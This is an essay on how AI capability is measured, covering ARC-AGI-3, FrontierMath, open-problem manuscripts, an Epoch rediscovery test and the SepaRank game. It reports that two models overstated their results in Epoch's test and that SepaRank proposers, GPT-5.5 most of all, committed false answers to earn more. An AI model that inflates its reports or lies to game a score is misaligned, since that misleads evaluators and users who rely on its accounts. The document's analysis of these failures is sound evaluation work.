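Here e is the player's efficiency on a level, which is (h/a)², capped at 1.15, where a is the number of actions the player used on that level and h is the median number used by people who completed it on their first encounter with the game. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A model completes the first level in h actions, needs 2h actions on the second and fails the third. It gets 1 point for the first level, 2 × ¼ = 0.5 for the second and nothing for the third, so its score is 1.5/6, or 25 percent. Trying everything until something works earns very little under this rule.

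The game format also has a built-in check against success for the wrong reason. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions. Opus wrongly assumed that clicking moved its character to a new place, but this happened to work on that level. The second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered. Both Opus and GPT-5.5 also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions as a result.

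In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 percent. The table shows how quickly this changed:

| Model | Results published | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

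### Adaptability, targeting or the setup

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup is the same for every company's models, and that a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the adapted setup.

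At its lowest reasoning setting above none, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent in the standard setup and 98 percent in the adapted one. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was puzzled by that model's poor results on simple games because it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the model not retaining its reasoning.

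But the setup can't explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI's models went from 0.43 to 62.7 percent between May and September in the same standard setup. The adapted setup also contains no information about the games. It is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players remember why they made their last move. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, and it shows how well a model performs when it has to choose what to write down.

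Targeting is harder to assess. By September, developers had had the public games for almost six months and knew what the test rewarded. An entry in the foundation's contest shows how much engineering can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. It tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. It scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard setup.

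Frieder's result shows that a system can score in the seventies without the most capable model available. Because the two scores come from different conditions, they don't show that Frieder's system is better at these games, let alone more intelligent. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one. Still, the engineers supplied a method for investigating games, not the rules of the hidden ones, which the system had to discover itself.

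The best evidence of real adaptability is how GPT-6 Astra played. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. It developed its own shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, calls the system impressive and welcomes its use of explicit symbolic models. He considers the robustness of this ability the key unknown and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

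Together these results make it very likely that the best models can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games from little experience of those games. A fixed set of exam questions could not have supported such a strong conclusion. The results still fall short of what Chollet's definition requires, because the score counts actions in the game but not earlier training. A child and a model may both need 30 actions to complete a level, but the model may have trained on thousands of similar games, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many.

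The score also does not count thinking time or expense. The run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it still holds that position. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal. Chollet has proposed a different criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Humanity's First Exam shows that people can still create such tasks, though its designers had to search for them. New versions of ARC-AGI are also being beaten sooner. Contest entries beat ARC-AGI-2 after about 20 months, and a commercial model beat ARC-AGI-3 in under six.

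### Problems with no answer to leak

Mathematicians can rule out memory more directly by asking questions whose answers nobody has published. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of original problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the top systems.

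Unpublished answers can still reach developers. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, though Epoch held back a set. Outsiders therefore have to trust that OpenAI didn't train on the ones it had, although its access doesn't show that it did.

A model can't have memorized the solution to an open problem, unless an overlooked paper already contains one. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs.

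The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That means it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Whether the number of attempts matters depends on what one wants to conclude.

The number of failed attempts matters little to the claim that the model can do original mathematics. Nobody produces a correct proof of an open problem by luck, so even a few would be strong evidence of mathematical ability. If the problems had been multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing would have produced about 1,000 right answers out of 4,000, and 372 would have been a terrible result.

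A mathematician with a new problem wants to know how likely the model is to help, and can't estimate that from the 372 successes without knowing how many problems it tried. The 9% success rate is a better guide, but only if the new problem resembles the 4,000 that OpenAI chose. A different selection could have produced a much higher or lower rate. The rate also counts partial progress as success, and more attempts per problem would probably have raised it. A list of successes alone can't distinguish a model that is good at all of mathematics from one that is excellent at a tenth of it. The failures would be informative too, because they could show whether the model struggles with particular fields or kinds of argument.

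### A discovery the models had not seen

A model's failure to solve an open problem proves little, because it may be that nobody could have solved it. Epoch AI avoided this difficulty in October 2026 by asking models to make a discovery that people had recently made but the models had not seen. The models had to invent a method of training AI models that worked as well as the one people had found. Testers knew that a solution existed and could measure how close the models came.

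After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their reports, so a grader who read only those reports would have rated them too highly.

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, but its success in mathematics did not carry over to this kind of research. One plausible reason is that every step of a proof can be checked, whereas machine learning experiments are slow and noisy, and the researcher has to judge which idea to test next.

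This evidence is limited because Epoch's test involved a single discovery, and both models are weaker than those that followed. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included information about the human method. Testers therefore need to keep finding new discoveries, because once one is public, it enters the training data of later models.

### Letting systems set the questions

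All these tests depend on people to write questions or find suitable discoveries. This work will get harder as models surpass the experts who write the tests, since a question that every system answers correctly doesn't help rank them. One proposal is to have the systems test each other, as chess players do. Chess players can be rated without an examiner who plays better than the champion, because ratings depend only on who beats whom.

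Questions are harder to arrange than chess games, because someone has to know the right answer. A system that sets its own questions could also ask "What number am I thinking of?", which no amount of intelligence would help to answer. In 2026 a group of researchers proposed a game called SepaRank to get around both problems:

1. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits in secret to an answer.
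2. Several other models each state a probability that the committed answer is yes.
3. The solvers are penalised by the square of their error. A model that says 0.9 loses 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no.
4. The proposer earns more the more widely the solvers' probabilities differ.

If four solvers answer 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.125 and the proposer scores well. If the question is about a secret number, sensible solvers will all answer 0.5, so the variance is zero and the proposer scores zero. To score well, a proposer has to find questions that some models can answer and others can't.

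The researchers tried this with 11 models, and the ranking largely agreed with existing benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average benchmark score. The trial was small, with wide margins of error, and the researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings.

It also revealed a serious weakness. Nobody checks that the committed answer is true, so a proposer can ask whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and commit to "no". In the version that used computer programs as questions, the researchers could check the true output, and false commitments earned proposers 2.4 times as much as honest ones. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.5, was also the least honest proposer. Solvers responded by predicting what each proposer would claim rather than what was true. Predicting an opponent takes some intelligence, but training a model for this game might make it better at lying without improving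 its reasoning.

Calibration also remains a problem. Agreement with existing benchmarks is reassuring in the range where those benchmarks work, but the game is meant to test systems beyond that range. The results would also only rank systems, as chess ratings do, so we could not tell from them whether the best system was good at anything outside the game.

### Whether a fixed test can show how a system copes with change

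Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith would regard all these repairs as inadequate. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they object to fixed benchmarks because each one samples a single set of conditions. They think the conditions of human life always change in ways that no sample of the past can represent.

A bet that multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances, illustrates the problem. Averaged over many people, money grows by 5 percent a round. But someone who keeps playing will win about half the time, and 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so they typically lose 10 percent every two rounds. An average across many cases can be a poor guide to how one case develops over time.

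Even so, a score can be evidence that a system will succeed under new conditions without guaranteeing it, just as exam results can for a student. We believe people can cope with the unexpected because we have seen many of them do it, and those observations are also limited and come from the past. If they can support a conclusion about people, similar evidence can in principle support one about machines.

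A fixed test can also include change. In ARC-AGI-3, each hidden game has rules the system has not met, so the test samples new situations. Suppose a system completes all 55 games in a hidden set, and the set is a random sample of the games the designers might have written. If the system would fail more than about 5 percent of such games, it had less than a 5 percent chance of completing all 55. A perfect run is therefore good evidence about new games of this type, but not about other types of change, such as a goal that shifts halfway through or another player who lies. Testers can cover those changes only by adding them to the test, and ARC Prize says it is exploring this direction with open-ended tasks.

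Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove machines incapable of general intelligence, and that regularly renewed tests are a partial remedy. But they predict that machines will fail if testers keep renewing the questions and hold them out of training, because, they argue, machines can't cope with sequences that are absent from their training material. Models have nevertheless succeeded at proving open conjectures and at the hidden games, though neither the proofs nor the games' rules were in their training material. Epoch's experiment fits the prediction better, but GPT-5.6 Sol did recover 15 percent of the gain from a method it had never seen. The 2026 results leave open how far such success extends beyond small games and mathematics.
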